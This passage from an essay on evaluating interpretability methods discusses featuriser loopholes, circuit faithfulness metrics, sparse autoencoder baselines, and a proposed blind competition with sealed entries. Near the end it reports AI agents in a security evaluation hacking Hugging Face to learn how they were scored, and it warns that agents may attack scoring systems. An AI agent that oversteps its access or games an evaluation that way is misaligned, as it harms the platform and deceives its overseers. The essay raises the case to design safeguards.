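3. The tester replaces the first feature with the one from 40 + 22, where the difference is 18. The features are now 0.4022 and 0.1325. No ordinary input gives this mismatched pair, so the featuriser is free to turn it back into any unused activation vector.
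4. With a difference of 18, the odd algorithm answers 18 + 25 + 25 = 68. The featuriser picks a vector that makes the network answer 68. The third assumption guarantees that one exists, and there are enough such vectors for every mismatched pair.

Because the featuriser contains all the answers, the claim passes even though the network never computed a difference. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

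Building such a featuriser would take complete knowledge of the network, and the theorem does not show that anyone could find one by training. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one, using sentences of the Mary and John type and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. They trained featurisers to find a variable that records the order of the names, and the flexible, non-linear ones scored 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the theorem does not cover them. The experiment is still more worrying than the theorem because it needed only ordinary training.

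### Limits on featurisers and tests on unseen names

The most direct response is to restrict the featuriser, as distributed alignment search does by allowing only rotations of the activation vector. In the largest Pythia model, the scores of such linear featurisers rose roughly in step with the model's ability and were nearly perfect only after full training, as a useful score should be. But linear featurisers sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also solve part of the task themselves. They would also miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly.

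Researchers had the same argument about probes. They tried measuring a probe's complexity, or checking how easily it could memorise, but never agreed on how much complexity to allow. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding this case by case for featurisers.

Testing on new inputs gave a clearer result. The flexible featuriser scored poorly when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in training. It had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test had missed the problem. However, testing on unseen names only detects a featuriser that has memorised its training examples. One that had learned a general rule would still pass, which was the worry about the non-linear entry in MIB's shared task. Training the same kind of featuriser on a random network should help to detect this second problem, because the inputs can usually be recovered from a random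 network too.

### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers disable the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices, including whether to cut whole components or single connections, what to replace them with, and whether to make the replacement at every word. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

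They then rescored the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, which had recovered 87% of the full network's logit difference. Cutting connections instead of components raised the score substantially. Replacing activity with values from another sentence instead of an average lowered it, as did making the replacement at every word. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which cuts specific connections at specific words, had a median score well above 100%.

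The score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, an average of 137.5%. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first. They also found that the circuit matched the network well on average but poorly on many individual sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

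The choice of intervention can also change which connections count as part of the correct circuit. In the Tracr network that calculates the share of "x" in a text, a connection from the input to an attention head carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every text of that length. Swapping in the signal from another text of the same length changes nothing, so the connection is not part of the circuit. The connection becomes essential if the intervention replaces the signal with zeros, because that removes the positions.

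An earlier comparison tested three circuit-finding methods that replace activity with activity from other texts, but it scored them against the answer key for replacing activity with zeros. None got a perfect score. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections, then scored all three against the matching key, and all three got perfect scores. The methods had lost points in the earlier comparison because the key was for a different kind of replacement.

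Miller and colleagues see this as a reason to specify exactly what the circuit should explain. Zeros are appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 predict that a name comes next. An average over similar sentences is better if the circuit only has to explain which name GPT-2 predicts. A benchmark that fixes the intervention, as MIB does, makes scores comparable, but a high score then supports a claim only about that intervention.

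### Sparse autoencoders against random ones

Researchers have usually compared sparse autoencoders by proxy scores, such as how accurately they rebuild a network's activations from a small number of features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) added tests closer to practical use, such as removing a misleading correlation from a classifier or making a model forget a subject. It found that better proxy scores did not reliably bring better practical results.

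In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether these scores show that an autoencoder has found a network's real features. They first made artificial activations from known directions. Each activation was a vector of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They configured four types of autoencoder with the correct number of directions and the correct number to use at a time, then counted a direction as found if some learned feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

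When all directions were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variation in the vectors but found almost none of the directions (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. It uses exactly the same number of features for every vector, which may limit the other solutions it can reach. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real networks, TopK found 43% and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variation. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many wrong combinations of directions come close to the right vector.

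Real language models have no such list, so Korznikov and colleagues built autoencoders with restricted training for comparison. One kept its feature directions fixed at random values. Another kept the weights that determine when each feature is active fixed at random values. A "soft-frozen" version could adjust its feature directions as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The table shows results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, with JumpReLU autoencoders in the first row and BatchTopK autoencoders in the others.

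| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random directions | Random activation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |
| Matching features to written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |

For the last row, a language model described each feature after reading texts that activated it, and a second copy of the model used the description to guess which other texts would activate the feature. Random guessing would score 0.5.

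The baselines with fully random parts were clearly worse than fully trained autoencoders at rebuilding activations and at changing facts, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that their baselines match trained autoencoders on all the standard measures. The close matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. Its directions can still learn a good deal, because a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and also have a cosine of 0.6 with an unrelated direction that training favours.

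The concept test is the exception, because completely random directions did as well there as trained ones. The autoencoder has 73,728 features, and the test picks the one that best separates examples of a concept from other texts. With that many features, some will fit by chance, so a high score on this test is hardly any evidence that training found the concept. Readers can learn something from the other scores if they can see what a random version achieves. Korznikov and colleagues say their results count against current evaluation methods, not against sparse autoencoders as such.

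### Matching claims to evidence

Many of these problems arise when researchers measure one thing and claim another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) addresses this by placing interpretability questions on a causal ladder. The usual rungs, from lowest to highest, are association, intervention, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

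A probe's accuracy is evidence of association and a patching result is evidence about an intervention, but neither establishes that the network uses a particular algorithm. The paper includes a pilot study that compares the wording of interpretability claims with the strength of their evidence, using a written codebook and a check of annotator agreement. Wording is easier to fix than a flawed metric, and a competition could mark entrants down for claiming more than their experiments show.

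### The 2026 Reproducibility Challenge

Checks like these are hard to publish because each usually concerns a single method or paper. BlackboxNLP (2026) created its Reproducibility Challenge for them, as part of a workshop in Budapest on 28 October 2026. The organisers cited the dead salmon paper as one of their reasons. They also cited a more encouraging finding, that sparse autoencoders steer a model's output well if researchers select the right features.

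Participants chose published papers and retested them in one or more of four ways:

- **Baselines:** tune the paper's baselines properly, or add random, trivial or newer ones.
- **Ablation:** remove parts of the method to see which ones produce the gains.
- **Generalisation:** try the method on other models, tasks or software.
- **Evaluation:** add other metrics, or ask people whether the results are useful in practice.

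The organisers welcomed negative results in all four. In the accompanying call for papers, BlackboxNLP encouraged authors to include random controls and report effect sizes.

The emphasis on baselines addresses the problem that Armstrong and colleagues found in search research. They collected scores from every relevant paper at two conferences, but the challenge let participants choose which results to retest, and people tend to choose results that are famous or already look doubtful. The entries can show whether particular findings hold up, but the share that fail would be a poor estimate of how often interpretability results fail in general.

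## How to design an interpretability competition that rewards insight

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* recommends that organisers decide what conclusion people should be able to draw from a score before choosing the data and metric, rather than leave others to work out what a win means. In this approach, borrowed from psychological testing, organisers list the conditions under which the conclusion would follow, gather evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

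### The claim a win should support

A competition could show that the winning method, given a small language model nobody has studied, produces a short account that predicts the effects of changes inside the model. Its predictions should be better than those of rival methods and of an investigator who can't look inside. No competition could establish the broader claim that a method "reveals how neural networks work".

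*The Benchmarking Epistemology* breaks such claims into separate inferences. Four matter here:

- **Generalisation** goes from the tested networks to others made in the same way. The entries must be independent of the test cases, which must be a large enough random sample.
- **Extrapolation** goes to other tasks, designs and metrics. The scores, or at least the rankings, have to hold up when these change.
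- **Conceptualisation** goes from the test to the broader ability it stands for, in this case from predicting a network's behaviour to understanding the network.
- **Decision** goes from a score to an action, such as releasing a model because a method found nothing wrong with it. This also depends on the cost of being wrong.

One failed inference can invalidate the whole conclusion, so organisers should put most effort into the weakest inference. For interpretability that is conceptualisation, the step from a score to a claim about understanding, because a program can predict well without anyone understanding anything. A competition on small networks can't support decisions about large commercial models, so the claim leaves them out. The claim also covers how methods rank rather than their exact scores, because ImageNet's rankings carried over to other image collections much better than its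 scores did.

### Mechanisms, predictions or useful work

Entrants could try to recover a mechanism, predict a network's behaviour or help somebody do a task. Recovering a mechanism is closest to what most people mean by understanding a network, but organisers can mark the answer only if they planted the mechanism.

Helping with a task is the criterion closest to practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons are useful for safety work. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A task allows such comparisons, but the result also depends on the skill of whoever uses the tool, as it did in AuditBench.

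Organisers can check predictions without an answer key by running the network and seeing what happens. This works for ordinary networks as well as planted ones.

The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to recover complete mechanisms. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and partly because there is a growing need to investigate why models have taken unwanted actions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

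These changes suggest that few people would use the results of a contest for complete explanations, but they don't directly support a contest on practical tasks. An investigator who asks what caused a model's action wants to know what the model would have done if something had been different, which is a question about an intervention. Some researchers also remain optimistic about mechanisms. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that networks are much easier to read than the field had believed, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of one improved image model are easy to interpret.

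Predicting the effects of interventions is therefore the best main target, with recovering mechanisms planted in networks as a second metric. Trials with human users would also be valuable, but they are slow and expensive, so it would make sense to start with the methods that do well in the competition.

### A blind protocol

Organisers can't simply copy CASP's blind format, because an interpretability researcher who has the network can run an intervention and read off the result. A prediction about a named intervention therefore proves nothing. Entrants have to commit themselves before anyone knows which interventions will count, and their predictions have to come from something that works without the network. A suitable protocol could run as follows:

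1. Each team sends in a program. The organisers run it, without an internet connection, on networks they have trained privately. The program can read every weight and activation and do any experiments it likes within a time limit.
2. For each network, the program writes an account. This is a much smaller program that takes a text and a list of altered components and returns the predicted effect. A page of plain language goes with it.
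3. The organisers seal the accounts. Only then do they draw the test interventions, using random numbers from a public source such as a later lottery draw.
4. They carry out the interventions on the network, run the accounts on a separate machine, and compare the results.

Each intervention would take a new text and replace the output of one to four attention heads with their output on another text. The effect is the one that *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses:

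effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the heads replaced)

Here M measures the behaviour, for example by the logit difference between two names. A network with 144 attention heads has about 17 million sets of four heads, so no program could try them all in advance.

Altering several heads together makes the test harder to pass by simple measurement. Suppose replacing head A lowers the logit difference by 0.3 and replacing head B lowers it by 0.2, but replacing both lowers it by 2.4 because each can compensate for the other. Adding the separate effects would predict a drop of only 0.5, while an account that identified B as a backup for A could get much closer. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) cites backup and self-repair as reasons one component's effect depends on the state of others.

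Parts of this protocol have precedents. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) describes a 2016 competition in which each team of statisticians wrote one script to analyse 7,700 datasets it could not see. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true answers. *ObserverBench* (2026) tests, on fresh cases, whether an estimate of a network's mechanism supports a declared intervention. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) has a system build a model of itself from the results of interventions, then scores that model on interventions not yet carried out. The last two works score predictions in a similar way, but neither is a contest between teams with sealed entries.

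A perfect score would still leave some uncertainty about the mechanism. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* points out that two models with different internal structures are indistinguishable if they respond identically to every intervention performed. A wider range of interventions narrows the possibilities, but the results support claims only within the range tested.

The protocol also excludes human experts, who found the best-known circuits by hand. The organisers could add a separate category for them, as CASP does. Human teams would get six of the networks for three weeks after the automatic programs have finished. Six networks are too few for a reliable ranking, but the teams could find something that every automatic method had missed.

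### The design in numbers

| Part | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, which decide the ranking | 24 (six of each of four designs) |
| Networks with planted answers | 12 (six circuits, six decision rules) |
| Untrained networks, for a control | 20 (five of each design) |
| Open practice networks | 8 |
| Scored interventions per network | 200 |
| Computing time per network | 8 processor-hours |
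| Maximum size of an account | 10 kilobytes |
| Entries per team | 2, one named in advance as official |
| Lead needed to win | 5 points |

The ordinary networks would be about the size of GPT-2 small. Training a new one at this size would take perhaps a few hours on a modern processor, and nobody could have tuned a method to it in advance. Commercial models are thousands of times larger and may work differently, so using larger networks would make the result more relevant. But the organisers could then train fewer of them, which would make the ranking less certain.

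Most random interventions hardly change the output, so an account that always predicted "no change" could score well. The organisers should run 10,000 interventions per network, then take 100 test items from the 1,000 with the largest effects and 100 from the other 9,000. Choosing items by effect size avoids the bias CASP introduced in 2026 by looking for targets that one program got wrong.

The score can borrow CASP's idea of counting near misses at several distances. If σ is the standard deviation of the 200 measured effects, then

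score = (P⅛ + P¼ + P½ + P₁) / 4

where P⅛ is the percentage of predictions within σ/8 of the measured effect, and so on. An entry with 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its predictions inside the four limits scores 60. As in CASP, this keeps a few wild errors from dominating.

The claim is about how methods perform across networks, so the sample size for setting the winning margin is 24, however many interventions the organisers run on each network. Suppose the gap between two entries varies from network to network with a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the average gap is then 8/√24, or 1.6 points. If 20 teams enter and one has the best method, any of the other 19 could falsely win by beating it by the full margin through luck. By the union bound, keeping the total risk of a false winner to 5% takes a margin of about 3.1 standard errors, which is 5 points.

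More interventions would help only a little. If a standard deviation of 8 points combines true variation of about 7 and measurement error of about 4, using 800 interventions instead of 200 halves the measurement error but lowers the standard deviation only to 7.3. Doubling the number of networks would shrink the margin by almost 30%.

The 8-point figure is a guess that the organisers would need to check by running the baselines on the practice networks. MIB's path-scoring entry was excellent on one model and close to random on another, so the true figure might be 16, and the margin would then have to be 10 points. Several entries may well finish within the margin, and the organisers should then announce them as joint winners. Naming a single winner can be misleading, though sponsors and journalists may prefer it. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition to predict how teenagers'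 lives would turn out, resampling the test data changed the winner for predicting school grades more than half the time.

If each team gets one official entry and sees no scores before the deadline, nobody can adapt to the test. But a simple bug could then waste a team's year of work. The practice networks and a public copy of the scoring program reduce that risk.

Without a size limit, a submitted program could contain a compressed copy of the network or a table of thousands of measured effects. Sutter and colleagues' featuriser passed its test by containing all the answers. In a network with 144 heads, the 144 single effects fit easily within a 10-kilobyte limit. A table of all 10,296 pairs, at two bytes each, would take about 20 kilobytes and would not fit, so entrants have to pick out the interactions that matter.

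Any size limit is arbitrary, and a network's true mechanism may be complicated. The organisers could ask for accounts of 1, 10 and 100 kilobytes and publish all three scores, but rank entries only by the 10-kilobyte score. A method that does well only at 100 kilobytes may have found something real that nobody can yet summarise.

### Baselines that a winner has to beat

The simplest baseline adds up the measured effects of single heads. A more demanding baseline is an AI agent that can send the network any text and gets the results of 2,000 random interventions, but never sees the network's weights or activations. The agent then writes an account under the same size limit.

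Zhong and colleagues give a mathematical reason for matching the outside evidence in this way. Suppose two investigators have the same record of a model's answers, and one also has the output of an interpretability tool. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information its output carries about the answer beyond what the record provides. If I is 0.02 nats, the gain can't exceed 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the record shows, I is zero and so is the gain. An investigator who had both the tool and a longer record might do better because of the longer record alone.

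The size of the shared record affects how useful a tool appears. In Pando, the gain from relevance patching on models without a true explanation grew to about 10 points when the agent saw only three of a model's decisions instead of ten. Organisers could therefore make results look more impressive by giving the outside agent little data, so they should publish its scores for several amounts of data. The baseline will also get stronger as agents improve. That makes scores from different years hard to compare, but it keeps claims about a tool's usefulness accurate, since users will have those agents too.

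A program might beat the addition rule because it has a good general formula for how any network of that design responds to patching. To check for this, the organisers would run the five leading programs on the 20 untrained networks and compare each program's lead over the addition rule there with its lead on the trained networks. If a program leads by 12 points on trained networks and 11 on untrained ones, little of its lead comes from anything the networks learned.

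This control takes only 800 processor-hours. But an entrant could write a program that detects random weights and deliberately scores badly on them, so somebody has to read the code. Random weights are also an extreme comparison. Networks from an early stage of training would be a stricter control, but they have already learned something, so it would be unclear what score to expect.

### Planted answers and the second metric

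The planted networks show whether an account that predicts well also names the right parts. The entry lists the heads in a planted circuit for six of them, and the facts that a planted decision rule uses for the other six. The organisers score both kinds of list by F1. If a car-buying rule uses price, mileage and age, and the entry lists price, mileage and colour, then its precision, recall and F1 are all two-thirds.

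A second metric can reveal a difference that the first one hides. On Pando's models without explanations, relevance patching raised accuracy in predicting decisions by only 4.7 points, but raised F1 for identifying the right facts by 16.8 points. Identifying which facts matter takes much less information than finding the exact thresholds, so relevance patching had found more than the accuracy showed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes five dimensions for evaluating interpretability methods and warns that no single one is enough.

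The official winner should have to lead on the main score and beat the best baseline on F1. Averaging the two metrics would be a mistake because large gains on artificial networks could hide poor results on ordinary ones, as happened in the DREAM gene network competitions.

The best objection to planted answers is that results depend heavily on how the organisers planted them, as Szablewski and colleagues found. One of their precautions, having an AI investigator read ordinary samples of each model's output, is worth copying. The investigator could partly work out the submarine behaviour from some models trained on documents, so they left those models out of the main results.

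The organisers could plant each of two rules in three ways, one of which mixes the new material into the network's normal training. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with Pando's rules. If an entry finds a rule only when it was planted in one way, the organisers should report that instead of an average.

### Assessors and a prize for being different

The scores can't show whether a winning entry contains an explanation or only a well-fitted formula. Three or four independent assessors should read the five leading programs and their plain-language descriptions without knowing who wrote them. They would check that each description matches what the program does and claims no more than the tests support. They could refuse to call an entry an explanation, but they could not change its score.

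As in CASP, assessors should not compete in the part they judge. That may be hard to arrange with as few entrants as MIB's shared task had. Expert reading is also slow. When the First Proof project tested AI systems on ten research problems in mathematics in 2026, 30 mathematicians vetted the answers, according to Nature. Limiting the assessors to five entries keeps the work manageable, although they will miss good ideas in entries that score poorly.

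A separate prize could go to the entry that most improves the leader's predictions when the organisers average the two. Suppose the leader scores 60 alone, 61 when averaged with a close copy, and 66 when averaged with a weaker method of a different kind. The weaker method would win the prize. The organisers would pick the winner using half of the ordinary networks, then use the other half to check whether the improvement was luck.

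The success of varied combinations in DREAM supports this rule. Variety also affects what people can conclude if everyone does badly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* asks whether the low scores in the Fragile Families Challenge mean that life outcomes are unpredictable. The 160 entries covered the relevant kinds of model, so a narrow choice of models doesn't explain the low scores, but the small dataset or missing information could still explain them. If five versions of the same attribution method all failed on the ordinary networks, nobody could conclude that those networks are impossible to explain.

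Deciding who wins the prize takes almost no computation. An entrant could aim for it by building a method solely to correct a known leader's mistakes, but that entrant would still have found something the leader's method lacks.

### The closest proposal from 2026

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition linked to a contest for AI systems that solve olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, such as different numbers. They must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. The test has 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases.

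This design has advantages over the blind protocol. It uses strong reasoning models, and its question matters to anyone choosing a model to rely on. Mathematicians write each solution as a program, so the organisers can generate as many variants as they need. Entries run offline on the organisers' machines.

However, an entry could win without examining the model's internals, because the rules allow any statistics about the model's outputs. In early tests on one model, a classifier based on the model's confidence reached 69% accuracy, compared with 58% for a probe on its activations and 50% for guessing. The uncertainty was 8 to 10 points each way, so the probe may not really be worse. Still, the winning entry could be a good measure of confidence, which would support a claim about choosing reliable models but not about understanding how they work.

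The 240 cases also provide less information than 240 independent cases would, because they come from only 30 problems, with eight cases each. For an entry that is right 69% of the time, the standard error is 3 points if all the cases are independent, but about 8 if the eight cases for each problem are always all right or all wrong. Štefánik and colleagues plan to estimate uncertainty by resampling test examples, but resampling whole problems would be safer. They also plan to limit submissions and show results on the private test set on a leaderboard as they come in, which will give entrants some of the feedback that a sealed deadline prevents.

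The organisers expect 20 to 40 good submissions, but if fewer than three teams enter, they sensibly plan to implement more of the existing methods themselves. The blind competition would need the same plan. With five teams instead of 20, its winning margin would fall to about 4 points, but a prize for being different would mean little.

### AI agents as entrants

AI agents can already do much of the work of developing an entry. Zhong and colleagues had the agent Claude Code try to improve on the methods in Pando. It tested 78 variants in about 25 hours, using about $600 of computing credits. The best variant beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on the kind of model used for development, 1.4 on other decision problems and 0.8 on models that gave false explanations. Most of these gains were within the margin of error, and the agent found no new source of information about the networks.

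A team with $10,000 could test more than a thousand variants at that price. On an open leaderboard, a limit on submissions would only encourage the team to register under several names. In the blind competition, the team can test its variants only on the practice networks, so the main danger is that the agent overfits to those networks and does worse on the real test. Registration should still require a named person, because a thousand official entries would increase the chance of a lucky winner, and each would use 288 processor-hours of the organisers' computing time.

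Agents may also attack the scoring system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. The blind protocol leaves little to steal, because the scoring program is public and the test interventions don't exist until the accounts are sealed. But the answers for the planted networks exist beforehand, so the organisers should keep them on a machine with no connection to the one that runs the entries.

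People and AI agents can compete in one ranking if the claim being tested is that a method works. Claims about what an AI system can do alone need tighter control. In First Proof's first round, anyone could try any system, and nobody could check whether people had helped. In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026), the project's team ran the systems itself. Organizers of an interpretability competition could do the same by giving several agents the practice networks and the rules, then entering whatever programs they produce.

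### Who would pay

Running 40 entries on 36 networks for 8 hours each takes 11,520 processor-hours. The untrained control brings this to about 12,300, or roughly $37,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Two organisers for a year, the assessors' fees and modest prizes would cost far more, and might bring the total cost to about $500,000. CASP's federal grant for 2024 was somewhat larger, and TREC cost an average of about $1.5 million a year in its first two decades.

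Large prizes may not be essential. Štefánik and colleagues were seeking a sponsor for awards of only $500 per track, but teams can apply for up to 10,000 hours on advanced processors, which may attract academic groups more than the prize money. The parent mathematics contest has prizes of $2.2 million and drew more than 4,000 teams the previous year, according to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website, but the subject may have attracted those teams as much as the money did.

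AI companies are the most obvious sponsors, since they would use the winning methods and could easily fund the whole competition. But their employees would be among the entrants, and they would want to hear that their own tools work. Random draws and automatic scoring protect the results, but a sponsor could still influence the choice of networks or stop paying after a bad year. NIST would be a more natural host because it has run TREC for decades. NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute also supported some of the work on Pando. Public money is not secure either, and CASP's grant lapsed. If several contributors committed to fund at least three rounds, the competition would depend less on any one of them.
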